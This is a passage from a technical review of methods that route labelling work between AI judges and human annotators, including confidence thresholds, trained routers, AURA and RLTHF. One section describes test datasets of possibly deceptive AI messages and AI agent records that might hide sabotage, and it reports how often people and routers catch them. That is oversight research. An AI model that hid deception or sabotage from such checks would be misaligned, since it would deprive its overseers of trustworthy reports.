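A developer who wants at most 10% errors among the kept labels could pick the loosest confidence threshold that meets this target on a sample of human-labelled pairs. But that threshold often meets the target only by luck, so it can fail on new pairs. With GPT-4-turbo, Jung and colleagues found that this approach met the target on new pairs only about half the time (47.5% of splits on summaries and 54.4% on chatbot answers).

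*Trust or Escalate* adds a margin for luck. For a single judge, the procedure is:

1. The developer sets the highest acceptable error rate, say 10%, and the acceptable chance of missing that target, also 10%.
2. People label a calibration set, a random sample of the pairs that the judge will face. Jung and colleagues used 500 pairs in their main experiments.
3. Starting with a very strict threshold, the developer counts the kept pairs in the sample and how many of the judge's labels disagree with the human ones.
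4. The developer calculates an upper bound: the highest true error rate at which so few disagreements would still occur at least 10% of the time.
5. If the bound is at most 10%, the developer loosens the threshold and repeats the test. At the first failure, the developer stops and uses the last threshold that passed.

With 100 kept pairs, the threshold passes with five disagreements, which give an upper bound of about 9.1%, but fails with six, which push the bound above 10%. The judge's error rate in the sample must therefore be about 5% to support a guarantee of 10%. With 400 kept pairs, the margin is smaller, and 31 disagreements, or nearly 8%, are acceptable. With fewer than 22 kept pairs, the threshold fails even if there are no disagreements.

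With this procedure, at least 90% of possible calibration samples are guaranteed to yield a threshold with a true error rate of at most 10% among kept labels. An error is a disagreement with the human label, which was the majority choice of several annotators for the summaries and one person's choice for the chatbot answers.

Jung and colleagues used three judges in sequence, passing each pair from Mistral-7B to GPT-3.5 and then to GPT-4-turbo when a judge's confidence was too low. On summaries with a 90% target, the judges labeled 55.7% of pairs and met the target in 90.8% of splits. On chatbot answers with an 85% target, they labeled 63.2% of pairs and met the target in 91.0% of splits. A developer who wanted every pair labeled would need people to label the remaining 44% of summary pairs and 37% of chatbot pairs.

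A guarantee therefore fixes the accuracy of the kept labels, but not the share of items sent to people. A budget fixes only that share. The guarantee also does not cover the labels that people give to the sent items. In a follow-up on the chatbot data, annotators disagreed more on the pairs where the judges abstained. An average of 81.5% of annotators chose the majority answer on those pairs, compared with 90.2% on kept pairs.

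SCOPE, the method of Badshah and colleagues, makes a weaker promise and keeps more labels. For a 10% target, each wrong kept label in the calibration set adds 0.9 to a running total and each right one subtracts 0.1. The method picks the loosest threshold at which the total is −1 or lower. This is the same as requiring

number of errors ≤ 0.1 × number of kept pairs − 1.

With 100 kept pairs, SCOPE allows nine errors, while *Trust or Escalate* allows five. SCOPE guarantees that the error rate among kept labels will be at most 10% on average over possible calibration sets and new pairs. An individual calibration set can still give a threshold that lets through too many errors.

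Badshah and colleagues calibrated on 1,000 pairs and tested on another 1,000 from the same benchmark, repeating this over 1,000 random splits. On the three main benchmarks, average error was between 9.7% and 9.9%. How many labels stayed with the judge depended on the judge and the task:

| Judge | MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.6% | 43.0% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.4% | 46.6% | 89.2% |
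| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.3% | 58.3% | 93.5% |

On JudgeBench, Qwen2.5-14B kept 11.4% of pairs and Qwen2.5-7B only 2.3%, so a guarantee that is practical for one kind of pair can be nearly useless for another.

The published proof of SCOPE's guarantee has a gap because it treats the threshold as if it depended on the calibration pairs and the new pair in the same way, when only the calibration pairs determine it. If a judge is wrong on 11% of pairs at every level of confidence, every threshold leaves 11% errors among the kept labels, so the method should keep nothing. Yet it will accept a threshold whenever the ten most confident labels in the calibration set are all right, which happens 31% of the time. The guarantee held in the paper's tests, where confidence helped predict whether a label was right, but it does not strictly hold for every judge.

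Noise in the human labels also makes these methods more cautious, because an annotator's mistake looks like an error by the judge. When Badshah and colleagues flipped 10% of the calibration labels at random, the share of Chatbot Arena pairs for which the method kept Llama-3.1-70B's label fell from 58.4% to 6.4%, and the true error rate among the kept labels fell to 2%. A developer with careless annotators would therefore send them nearly all the pairs.

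### From a cheap judge to a stronger one

The same threshold rule can pass items to a more expensive AI judge instead of a person. In Li and colleagues' tests, JEV, which returns a probability for each label and writes no text, cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, compared with $12.18 for GPT-6 Astra. With the threshold set at 0.9 in advance, JEV labeled 68.5% of 1,610 new pairs itself and passed the rest to GPT-6 Astra. The combination was right on 93.4% of pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 Astra alone, and cost 41% as much.

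The savings shrink when the cheap judge is weak. In a live test on 570 pairs, JEV alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6 Astra. Combining the two matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy but sent it 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the cost. Li and colleagues did not test a final step in which people label the pairs where the second judge has low confidence.

### Subgroups and shifts in the data

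An overall error rate of 10% among kept labels can hide a much higher rate in one group. If 90% of the kept pairs are ordinary chat with 8% errors and the other 10% are medical questions with 28% errors, the overall rate is 10% and the guarantee holds.

Li and colleagues saw this happen when they paired JEV with GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. They chose a threshold on 96 pairs, two-thirds of them from RewardBench, aiming to lose at most two points of accuracy compared with the stronger judge alone. On new pairs, the combination gained 0.8 points on RewardBench but lost 4.8 on JudgeBench. The RewardBench pairs had dominated the choice of threshold, which was too loose for the harder JudgeBench pairs.

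Both guarantees also hold only if the calibration pairs and the new pairs come from the same source. When Badshah and colleagues calibrated on RewardBench and tested on the harder MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, the error rate among kept labels rose to between 15% and 20%, up to twice the 10% target. When they calibrated on the harder datasets and tested on RewardBench, errors stayed well below 10%, but the judges kept fewer labels than the target allowed.

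Milder changes may do no harm. Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one group of chatbots and tested on answers from others, and still met every target in more than 90% of splits. This matters for preference training because each new version of a model produces answers that the old calibration set does not contain. But the calibration and test prompts came from the same dataset, so the test does not show what happens when users start asking about new topics.

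Separate thresholds for separate groups help if the developer knows in advance which groups matter, but each additional group needs its own human labels. In simulations, Li and colleagues compared ways of choosing JEV's threshold from about 100 labelled pairs. When they used only the measured loss of accuracy, the chosen threshold lost more than two points in about 45% of draws. Adding a margin for sampling error reduced this to about 5%, and choosing separate thresholds for RewardBench and JudgeBench reduced it to 0.6%.

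### Confidently wrong labels

Confidence routing fails mainly when the judge is confidently wrong, because those items never reach a person. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, the AI mislabelled about 236 of the 1,918 sentences. The published accuracies imply that about 111 of those errors were among the 280 sentences sent to people. The other 125, more than half, stayed in the dataset.

Loosening the rule to send more items to people would not have solved this. On the items kept by the AI judge, the AI was right about 92% of the time and the human majority about 82%. Sending them all to people would have fixed some of the 125 errors but replaced more right labels with wrong ones. Human labels would have helped only if the router could pick out the confident AI labels that were likely to be wrong, and it could not do that from the confidence score.

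How many errors escape depends on the judge. Li and colleagues counted the share of each judge's errors that came with a confidence of at least 0.9:

| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | 21% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 68% |

If each pair is judged in only one order, a router with a threshold of 0.9 would thus miss more than half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors on both benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra was much more accurate than JEV on JudgeBench, but it made a larger share of its errors with high confidence.

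Style can make these errors more common. On RM-Bench, which presents the same answers in plainer and more elaborate versions, JEV was wrong on 7.9% of its confident labels when the worse answer was more elaborate, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would have removed most of these errors, but it would also have meant sending 76% of the pairs.

On some tasks, no confidence threshold helps. Li and colleagues asked JEV whether each of 200 general chatbot responses contained made-up content, without giving it a reference text. JEV agreed with the human labels 53.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91 and an AUROC of 0.50. GPT-5.4 did little better, with 56.0% agreement and an average confidence of 0.96.

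AI judges often make the same mistakes, so a second judge is also a poor check on confident labels. On 2,332 items where JEV's confidence was 1, JEV and GPT-6 Astra were both right or both wrong on all but two. About 50 of JEV's labels were wrong according to the benchmarks, and comparing the two judges would have exposed almost none of them. Some of these apparent errors are probably mistakes in the benchmarks. A researcher checked 26 factual items that both judges had supposedly got wrong and found that the evidence contradicted the benchmark's label on 24.

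Confidence routing can therefore leave the most biased labels in the training data. If a judge favours elaborate answers, human annotators will correct some of its labels on pairs where this bias left it unsure, but they won't see the pairs where the bias was strong enough to make it confident.

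## Routers trained to predict where the judge fails

A confidence threshold treats items alike when the judge is equally confident about them. A trained router can also use an item's content and the judge's accuracy on similar items. If a judge is often confidently wrong about long coding answers, the router can learn this and send such pairs to people, but it has to be trained on items that people have already labelled.

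### From labelled items to a router

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. The developer draws a random sample of items and collects a human label and an AI label for each. A sample of items that an earlier router sent to people won't do, because it leaves out the confident mistakes that the earlier router missed.
2. The developer marks each item 1 if the two labels agree and 0 if they differ.
3. A program turns each item into features. These can describe the prompt and answers, for example through embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. They can also include the judge's outputs, such as its confidence, or its hidden states, the numbers inside the model as it reads the item.
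4. The developer fits a model that predicts the mark from the features. In the simplest case, the predicted probability of agreement is sigmoid(w · x + b), where x holds the features and training sets the weights w and the constant b.
5. On separate items, the developer chooses the threshold below which the router sends an item to people.
6. The developer tests the router on tasks that were not in the training sample.

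Developers often skip the last step and test on a random part of the same data. A router can then score well just by identifying the task. Suppose the data is half chat pairs and half coding pairs, and a judge is right on 95% of the chat pairs and 60% of the coding pairs. A router that only distinguishes code from chat has an AUROC of 0.75 on the combined data, but 0.5 within each task.

### What the router should predict

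The marks in step 2 record whether the judge agreed with one person. A developer might instead want to know whether the judge is wrong, whether a person would do better, or whether a human label would improve the reward model trained on the data. A router trained on one of these targets can do badly on another.

A router trained to predict where the judge and a person disagree can send the wrong pairs to people, because sometimes the person is the one who is wrong. If both are right on 80% of pairs, with independent errors, they disagree on 32% of pairs, and the person is wrong in half of those cases. This matters most when human accuracy varies between pairs, as it usually does. If it were the same on every pair, disagreement would still rise as the judge got worse. Suppose the judge has a 90% chance of being right on one pair and a person has a 60% chance, while on a second pair the judge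 has a 70% chance and the person 90%. The expected disagreement is 42% on the first pair and 34% on the second, so the router would send the first pair to a person before the second, even though the judge's label is more likely to be right on the first.

Even a perfect prediction of the judge's errors would not show where people do better. Shi and colleagues looked at items on which at most three of five answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed. When people and Sonnet disagreed on these items, people were right in 33 cases and Sonnet in 17 on cultural knowledge questions, but people were right in 11 and Sonnet in 17 on reasoning puzzles. Of these items, only the cultural questions were worth sending to people.

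A judge can also be uncertain because people disagree. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, trained a small regression to separate this uncertainty from the judge's ignorance. The judge predicts how a group of annotators would divide, and the regression estimates how many human labels that prediction is worth. If five of ten annotators have chosen A and five B, an even split is well established, and another label adds little information. A label adds much more when nobody has labelled the item and the judge is only guessing an even split. A router that ranks items by total uncertainty gives these two items almost the same priority.

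Lail tested this on 3,113 sentence pairs with 100 human labels each. When a tenth of the items were sent to people, ranking by the judge's estimated ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for total uncertainty. But sending the items with the fewest existing labels removed 14.3. The regression's estimates of the judge's trustworthiness were about the same for every item, so they added little to the label counts.

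The effect of human labels on a reward model is the hardest target for a router to learn, because it can't be observed from any single item. To measure it, a developer would have to train reward models with and without certain human labels and compare the results. None of the routers in this section was tested this way. Their reported results measure the accuracy of labels or answers.

### A router for content moderation

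*LLM Performance Predictors* used this procedure for content moderation, where a language model decides whether a post breaks a rule. The model could answer yes, no, "inconclusive evidence" if the post lacked context, or "inconclusive definition" if the rule didn't cover the case. The researchers suggest sending posts that lack context to senior reviewers, and gaps in the rules to the people who write them.

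The router's features were these two flags, the model's stated confidence and several measures of its token probabilities, such as the gap between the two most likely answers. A ridge regression, which is a linear regression that penalises large weights, combined them to estimate whether the model was right. The researchers left out features from written reasoning because asking the model to write out its reasoning raised its confidence and worsened its calibration.

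On English texts, the trained router had a higher AUROC than the best single signal for all seven models tested, though the difference was tiny for GPT-4o. For GPT-4o mini, AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.93. The test set had about 900 items, including 150 model errors. The published scores imply that a threshold on token probability sent 339 items to people and caught about 119 of the errors, while the trained router sent fewer than half as many items (148) and caught about 105.

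The results were weaker on videos in 12 languages, where the trained router had a higher AUROC than a single signal for only three of nine models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the router's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 for a single signal. This may be partly because the video routers trained on about 800 examples, compared with 3,500 for the text routers.

The reported savings are less convincing than the AUROC results. For GPT-4o mini, the paper reports a cost of $38 with routing and $127 for accepting every label. But its formula counts each caught error twice, because it removes the cost of a missed error and then subtracts that cost again. The published figures imply that a missed error costs about $0.85 and a review about $0.54, so the 148 reviews alone cost $80. Adding $38 for the 45 missed errors gives $118, a saving of 7%.

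At these prices, reviews save money only if at least 64% of the labels sent for review are wrong. About 71% were wrong for GPT-4o mini and 62% for GPT-4o, so accepting every GPT-4o label would have been slightly cheaper.

### AURA

Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*, built a system for preference pairs that trains its predictor and chooses new items for people in the same loop. It starts with a small set of pairs that people have checked, and repeats these steps:

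1. **Features.** An existing reward model, which stays unchanged, turns the prompt and each answer into a list of numbers. AURA subtracts the list for the answer that the judge rejected from the list for the answer it chose.
2. **First estimate.** A small neural network uses this difference to estimate p, the probability that a person would agree with the judge. It trains on the checked pairs and on unchecked pairs for which AURA's current estimate is confident.
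3. **Neighbours and anchors.** AURA starts from log(p / (1 − p)) and adds weighted evidence. One part measures whether p is close to the estimates for similar pairs. Another measures whether the pair looks more like checked pairs on which people agreed with the judge or like those on which they disagreed. These checked pairs are called anchors. A sigmoid turns the sum back into a probability.
4. **Spreading evidence.** Uncertain pairs receive further evidence from the anchors most similar to them. Suppose the estimate is 0.50. Supporting evidence of strength 0.2 closes a fifth of the gap to 1 and raises it to 0.60. Opposing evidence of strength 0.1 then removes a tenth, which leaves 0.54.
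5. **Choosing pairs for people.** AURA ranks unchecked pairs by a weighted score, which is higher for pairs with an estimate near 0.5, a large potential effect on the network, little similarity to checked pairs, or a lot of supporting evidence from step 4. People label the top pairs, which become new anchors.

The loop ends when the estimates settle or the budget runs out. AURA then keeps the judge's label if the estimate is at least 0.5 and otherwise reverses it. It can reverse a label without asking a person because a preference pair has only two possible labels. AURA therefore corrects some labels automatically in addition to routing.

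The neighbour evidence in step 3 is high whenever a pair's estimate matches those of its neighbours, even if all of them are probably judge errors. A high value always raises the estimated chance that the judge is right, so a whole cluster of errors can go uncorrected.

Zhang and colleagues tested AURA on human-labelled pairs from Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench. They compared it with standard classifiers that used the same features and had human labels for 3%, 20% or 80% of the pairs. The table shows some of the results, with a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, as the comparison:

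| Judge and task | Judge alone | Random forest (human labels) | AURA (human labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, coding | 63.9% | 63.2% (590) | 67.2% (101) |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 67.2% | 68.0% (564) | 70.1% (96) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, facts | 66.4% | 66.6% (553) | 69.2% (94) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, coding | 53.7% | 59.2% (1,777) | 77.7% (279) |
| Mistral-7B, coding | 50.3% | 58.9% (1,648) | 72.9% (262) |

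AURA beat every classifier trained on 3% or 20% of the pairs. A classifier trained with human labels for 80% of the pairs beat AURA only for GPT-5.4 mini, on mathematics and facts.

For the stronger judges (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash), AURA added 67 to 105 correct labels per dataset using 87 to 102 human labels, or roughly one correct label per human label. People labelling 100 random coding pairs would have corrected about 36 of GPT-5.4's labels. AURA does better than random checking, but by much less than its advantage over the classifiers suggests.

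The comparison with the classifiers may also be uneven. AURA fixes checked pairs at their human labels, and the paper's definition of accuracy doesn't exclude these pairs, so AURA may get credit for them. The classifiers clearly got no such credit. The random forest scored 64.1% on coding pairs, while a developer who used human labels for 80% of the pairs and GPT-5.4's labels for the rest would match the human labels on about 93%.

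The gains for the weak judges are much larger and harder to explain. With Qwen2.5-7B on coding, AURA added about 2,130 correct labels, though it used only 279 human labels. One possible explanation is that the reward model behind the features, which was trained on preference data, is a better judge than Qwen, and that AURA is replacing Qwen's verdicts with something close to the reward model's. Zhang and colleagues did not report how accurate the reward model's own verdicts were.

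That still would not explain why AURA reached 78% on coding when it started from Qwen's labels but only 67% when it started from GPT-5.4's. Both runs used the same kind of features to predict human choices. The Qwen dataset was three times as large and may have contained easier pairs, but a random forest with more than 7,000 human labels reached only 60% on it. Until someone explains the difference, the results for the stronger judges are a better guide to what AURA can do.

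Most of the benefit came from correcting labels that no person had checked, and choosing which pairs people label contributed little. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on coding, the full system reached 66.9% accuracy, and the same system with randomly chosen pairs reached 66.4%, a difference of about 15 labels out of 2,820. When step 4 no longer spread evidence, accuracy fell to 53.4% because AURA reversed 2,250 labels.

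### Eight tests on safety tasks

Shi and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether a router can predict when people would do better than an AI. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 paid raters on 3,957 items from eight datasets. The items included factual questions, puzzles, AI messages that might be deceptive, household robot tasks that might be unsafe, and records of AI agents that might hide sabotage.

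These are safety-related judgments with reference answers, except for a set of 800 pairs of chatbot replies that involves personal preference. For those pairs, the reference is the choice of the person in the original conversation. The raters saw the replies without the earlier conversation and matched that person's choice on 46.1% of the test pairs, slightly less often than guessing would.

For each item, the human answer was the most common one among three raters. It was right on 62.5% of items, and Sonnet's answer was right on 65.3%. An oracle router would have been right on 78.0%, which is Sonnet's score plus the 12.7% opportunity mentioned earlier. Some of this room for improvement comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. They accepted only datasets on which a test model scored below 70%, and rejected several safety tests because models already did too well on them.

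The researchers tried to capture this gain with four confidence signals, several ways of rescaling them, and three routing rules. One rule compared the confidence of the two sources, another applied a threshold to the AI's confidence, and the third used regressions to predict whether each source was right. The researchers picked the best rule for each of 260 combinations of dataset, signal, rescaling, and human-AI pairing after seeing the test results. Even so, routing averaged 0.3 points below using the better source alone.

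The better source in each dataset is also known only afterwards, so this is a demanding comparison. Across all 3,163 test items, choosing between Sonnet and the raters by how consistent each source's answers were gave 67.9% accuracy, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone. The improvement is small but unlikely to be due to chance. However, this rule needs human answers to every item before it can choose, so it saves no human work. A threshold on Sonnet's consistency alone could save work. It sent about 10% of items to people and reached 67.8% accuracy, but that improvement could be due to chance.

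### Why better calibration did not help

The confidence signals discriminated only moderately. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini 3 Flash. Agreement among the human raters, used as a measure of their confidence, had an AUROC of 0.64.

Rescaling made the judge's confidence scores better calibrated, but not much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A common method, Platt scaling, passes the scores through a fitted sigmoid curve. If the judge is right less often than its scores imply, the curve might turn 0.95 into 0.80 and 0.90 into 0.72. The items stay in the same order, so a router that sends the 100 least confident items to human annotators still sends the same 100.

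Calibration can matter when a router compares the AI's confidence with a person's, because the two numbers must mean the same thing. But the rescaled scores were calibrated only on average. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 4 to 9 points over all datasets together and 14 to 18 within a single dataset. For example, if a model always reports 70% confidence and is right on 90% of one task and 50% of another equally large one, it is perfectly calibrated over the two together but off by 20 points on each.

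### Reading the model's hidden states

Shi and colleagues also trained routers using the internals of an open model, Qwen3.5-9B. The first was a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's hidden states to predict whether the model's answer was right. For the second, they fine-tuned a small add-on to the model to make the same prediction from the question, reasoning and answer. For the third, they sampled many versions of such an add-on and used the average of their predictions as the confidence.

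These three methods predict whether the model is right, and the router then compares that prediction with the raters' confidence. A fourth method, a probe for human advantage, directly predicted whether a person would do better than the model. Its input was the hidden states for the question before the model answered, and it was trained on 794 questions with known human and model results. It is the closest of the four to the gain rule.

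| Task | Model alone | People alone | Fine-tuned add-on | Probe for human advantage | Oracle router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies | 41.0% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 45.1% | 62.1% |
| Puzzles and language | 40.3% | 39.9% | 41.6% | 44.1% | 56.7% |
| Cultural knowledge | 61.5% | 71.2% | 71.4% | 71.2% | 81.4% |
| Web facts | 7.9% | 80.4% | 75.8% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Deceptive messages | 36.9% | 46.9% | 46.9% | 47.7% | 53.9% |
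| Bias and fairness | 48.3% | 37.9% | 39.7% | 44.8% | 65.5% |
| Unsafe robot tasks | 76.9% | 84.7% | 85.5% | 84.7% | 90.8% |
| Sabotage by agents | 63.8% | 61.0% | 66.7% | 61.0% | 83.8% |

No method consistently beat the better single source. The probe for human advantage got 13 more of the 3,147 items right than people alone, raising accuracy from 64.6% to 65.0%. It sent 95.8% of items to people, so it saved hardly any human labels. Relying mostly on people was sensible, since the model alone was right on only about 53% of all items, but a developer could have reached nearly the same accuracy by sending every item to people.

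The fine-tuned add-on seems to have learned mostly which tasks suit people. In four of the datasets, it chose the human answer on 82% to 96% of items. Compared with always using the human answer, choosing the model's answer on the rest gained two correct answers on cultural knowledge and four on robot tasks, lost 11 on web facts, and made no difference on deceptive messages.

A router needs to estimate both the model's accuracy and human accuracy to calculate the gain, and human accuracy may be harder to predict. In a separate test on 536 items, the add-on predicted the model's accuracy with an average within-dataset AUROC of 0.73. The same kind of add-on, trained to predict human accuracy, reached 0.61.

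### Written rules about who does better

Another router used written rules instead of confidence. The researchers drew the rules from an earlier study of where people had beaten AI, and gave them to GPT-5.4 mini. It sent an item to people if the item involved a question that a web search could answer, signs of social manipulation or everyday fraud, a slow mechanical task such as counting characters, or a judgment that depends on shared culture. The remaining items went to the AI judge, which in this test was also GPT-5.4 mini.

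Averaged over the eight datasets, this router was about one point less accurate than the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. It was 4.6 points better on deceptive messages and 6.9 points worse on cultural knowledge. It was also unstable, as adding eight worked examples to the instructions switched 20 of 54 logic puzzles between people and the AI. The model described the same puzzles once as mechanical work for people and once as formal reasoning for the AI.

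On the deception, sabotage and robot tasks, both versions of the written rules and the confidence signal based on agreement among the AI's samples all missed the same 59% or so of the corrections that people could have made. On the other five datasets, all three missed only 3% to 4%. Some of the losses came from unanimous AI answers. In each of 39 unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times, and the router kept it although the raters were right.

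### When people see the AI's suggestions

A router's gain also depends on what raters see while they work. Shi and colleagues tested two forms of AI help. In one, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason but without Sonnet's confidence in each. In the other, Gemini divided the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

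Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's smaller questions. But people corrected far fewer AI errors. Human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items Sonnet got wrong, and from 36.2% to 21.8% on items Gemini got wrong. On items the AI got right, human accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 points with Gemini.

For a router, showing people Sonnet's suggestions does more harm than good. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of items, so its suggestions reduced the oracle router's gain over Sonnet from 12.7 to about 7.1 points. A router trained on data from people working alone would also overestimate what people with AI help can contribute.

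Offering alternatives did not protect raters from the AI's mistakes. When Sonnet's top suggestion was wrong but another was right, raters who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time on deceptive messages and 16% on chatbot replies. Gemini's method was supposed to leave the difficult parts to people, but on cultural questions it answered 96% of the smaller questions itself.

The researchers ran the conditions as separate studies and could not confirm that raters were assigned at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. The AI helpers also lacked web search, which the models in the main comparison had for factual and cultural questions. This may help explain why Sonnet's suggestions reduced human accuracy on web facts by 26.3 points. In the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, search results and quotations without the AI's verdict did not have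 this effect.

### Why the results differ

The difference is partly due to how much room each test left for improvement. The moderation study assumed perfect reviewers, so routing could in principle correct every model error. In Shi and colleagues' study, people were slightly less accurate than Sonnet, and sending an item to a person could replace a right answer with a wrong one.

The routers also differed in how well they separated useful transfers from harmful ones. With an opportunity of 12.7% and a risk of 15.5%, a router that sends people half of the opportunity items breaks even if it also sends them 41% of the risk items. To see how much discrimination is needed, suppose that the router's scores for the two kinds of item follow bell curves of equal width. With the best threshold, the gains over the AI would be:

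| AUROC between opportunity and risk items | Gain over the AI alone |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 points |
| 0.7 | 2.8 points |
| 0.8 | 5.0 points |
| 0.9 | 7.6 points |
| 1.0 (oracle router) | 12.7 points |

For an AUROC of 0.6, this calculation gives a gain of about 0.9 points, which matches the gain in Shi and colleagues' combined test results. Their confidence signals had a higher AUROC, but on the different task of predicting whether the AI was right. Items on which the AI is unsure are often difficult for people too, so a score can be good at finding the AI's errors but poor at finding the ones people would correct.

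There is little evidence that trained routers work on new tasks. The moderation study trained and tested separate routers within each dataset, and AURA corrected the same collection of pairs that its human labels came from. Shi and colleagues kept two datasets out of training. On these, a regression on the confidence of Sonnet and the raters beat Sonnet by 1.5 points on cultural knowledge and 0.9 on sabotage, though the second gain could be chance. The written rules, which came from an entirely different set of tasks, did not help on average.

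If a router mostly learns which tasks suit people, a developer can learn the same thing more simply by collecting human and AI labels for a sample from each task. When only one of the two labels is correct on 28% of items, as in Shi and colleagues' data, 100 items per task give the difference in accuracy with a standard error of about 5 points. That is precise enough to detect a gap like the one on web facts, where people beat Qwen by more than 70 points, but not a gap of two or three points.

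The quality of human labels affects both the router's training and its testing. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that combining several raters' answers into one label can make AI judges appear to match or surpass people when the raters disagree. With a fairer human baseline, people did better overall than the AI judges on all three benchmarks. A router trained on the unfair comparison would send the AI judge too many items on which raters disagree.

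Small differences in how researchers collect labels can have similar effects. In an early version of Shi and colleagues' data, questions about web facts had about seven ratings each from people working alone and three from people with AI help. The larger group's majority vote was more accurate, which made AI help look worse than it was. On cultural questions, the software discarded 26% of the answers from people working alone because of their formatting, but almost none from people using Gemini's smaller questions, which made AI help look better than it was. The researchers found and corrected both problems, but a router trained on the uncorrected data would have learned them as differences in human ability.

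## Using a reward model to find labels that people should correct

AURA took its features from a ready-made reward model. Another approach is to train a new reward model on the AI judge's labels, then look for labels that the model contradicts or barely supports even though it was trained on them. Those labels are more likely to be wrong, so people correct them first. The method doesn't need confidence scores from the judge, and it can start without any human labels.

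### Why a reward model contradicts some of its training labels

A reward model has to fit all its labels with one scoring rule. Suppose it scores 100 pairs the same way, each with a detailed answer and a brief one, and the judge picked the detailed answer in 80 of them. The training loss is lowest when the detailed answer scores ln(80/20) = 1.39 points higher. The reward difference (the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's) is then +1.39 for those 80 pairs and −1.39 for the other 20, so a developer would send the 20 to people.

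This works only if most of the labels are right. If the brief answer is really better in all 100 pairs, the method flags the 20 correct labels and passes the 80 wrong ones. If the judge picked the detailed answer every time, the method flags nothing. Reward differences reveal labels that are inconsistent with the others, so they can miss a bias that the judge applies consistently.

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used the method on human labels. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which people compared chatbot answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and averaged the reward differences. About 25% of the pairs had a negative average. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 validation pairs with the highest differences, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. A strongly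 negative difference was therefore a good sign that GPT-4 would reverse the label, while a difference near zero was almost no help in telling which answer was better.

### How RLTHF works

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, turned this into a scheme for combining AI and human labels. The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, and most of the team worked at Microsoft. The scheme has eight steps:

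1. **AI labels.** GPT-4o receives a description of the task and the criteria for a good answer, and labels every pair.
2. **Reward differences.** The developer trains a reward model on these labels and calculates the reward difference for each pair.
3. **The curve.** A program ranks the pairs from the highest difference to the lowest and finds two points where the curve bends sharply. Above the upper one, the "elbow", most labels should be right. Below the lower one, the "knee", many more should be wrong.
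4. **A quick check.** The user looks at a few pairs from the top of the curve, fewer than 0.1% of the data. If the user often disagrees with GPT-4o there, the developer rewrites the instructions.
5. **Automatic flipping.** The "reflection point" is where the reward difference is the negative of its value at the elbow. The program reverses all labels beyond this point without asking anyone.
6. **Human labels.** People label pairs from the reflection point back towards the knee. By default, they label 4% of the pairs in each round.
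7. **A new training set.** This contains the human-labelled pairs and the AI-labelled pairs from the upper part of the curve. The amplification ratio, normally 4, is the number of times each human-labelled pair appears. The back-off ratio sets how far above the knee the AI-labelled pairs must be to stay in. It starts at 60% and falls to 10% from the sixth round on.
8. **Retraining.** The developer trains a new reward model, calculates a new curve and returns to step 5.

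For example, if the elbow is at +2 and the knee at 0, the reflection point is at −2:

| Reward difference | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Above +2 | Keep the AI label |
| 0 to +2 | Keep the AI label, except on pairs too close to the knee |
| −2 to 0 | Send to people, starting from −2 |
| Below −2 | Reverse the AI label |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of +2 gives the AI label an 88% chance of being right and a difference of −2 gives it 12%. The scheme assumes that strong disagreement is as informative as strong agreement, so it reserves human effort for the pairs in between.

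Xu and colleagues ran the loop on a random quarter of each dataset, then used the final reward model to label the whole dataset. Every label in the finished dataset therefore comes from the reward model, and the labels from GPT-4o and people are used only to train it.

### What RLTHF achieved

The tests used two datasets: HH-RLHF, with 161,000 training pairs, and TL;DR, with 93,000 pairs of Reddit post summaries. On HH-RLHF, accuracy on separate test pairs rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o alone to 89.6% when people labeled 6% of the data. On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% when people labeled 7%.

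The 6% and 7% are shares of the full datasets. The loop ran on a quarter of the data, so people labelled about 24% of the HH-RLHF pairs and 28% of the TL;DR pairs in that quarter, or roughly 9,700 and 6,500 pairs. These counts are more useful for planning than the percentages of the full datasets. Using a half or a quarter of the data gave better results than spreading the same number of human labels over all of it, but an eighth seemed to contain too little variety.

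With human labels for 6% of the data, RLTHF gained 15.9 times as much accuracy per human label as random selection did on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. These ratios imply that random selection gained about one point on HH-RLHF and less than two on TL;DR. But the random baseline mixed human labels into GPT-4o's without repeating the human labels or removing doubtful AI labels. The comparison therefore tests the whole RLTHF procedure and does not show how much the choice of pairs contributed.

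An ablation, which switches off parts of a system to see what they contribute, suggests that choosing the pairs was not enough. It used the weaker GPT-4o mini for the first labels and ran for five rounds:

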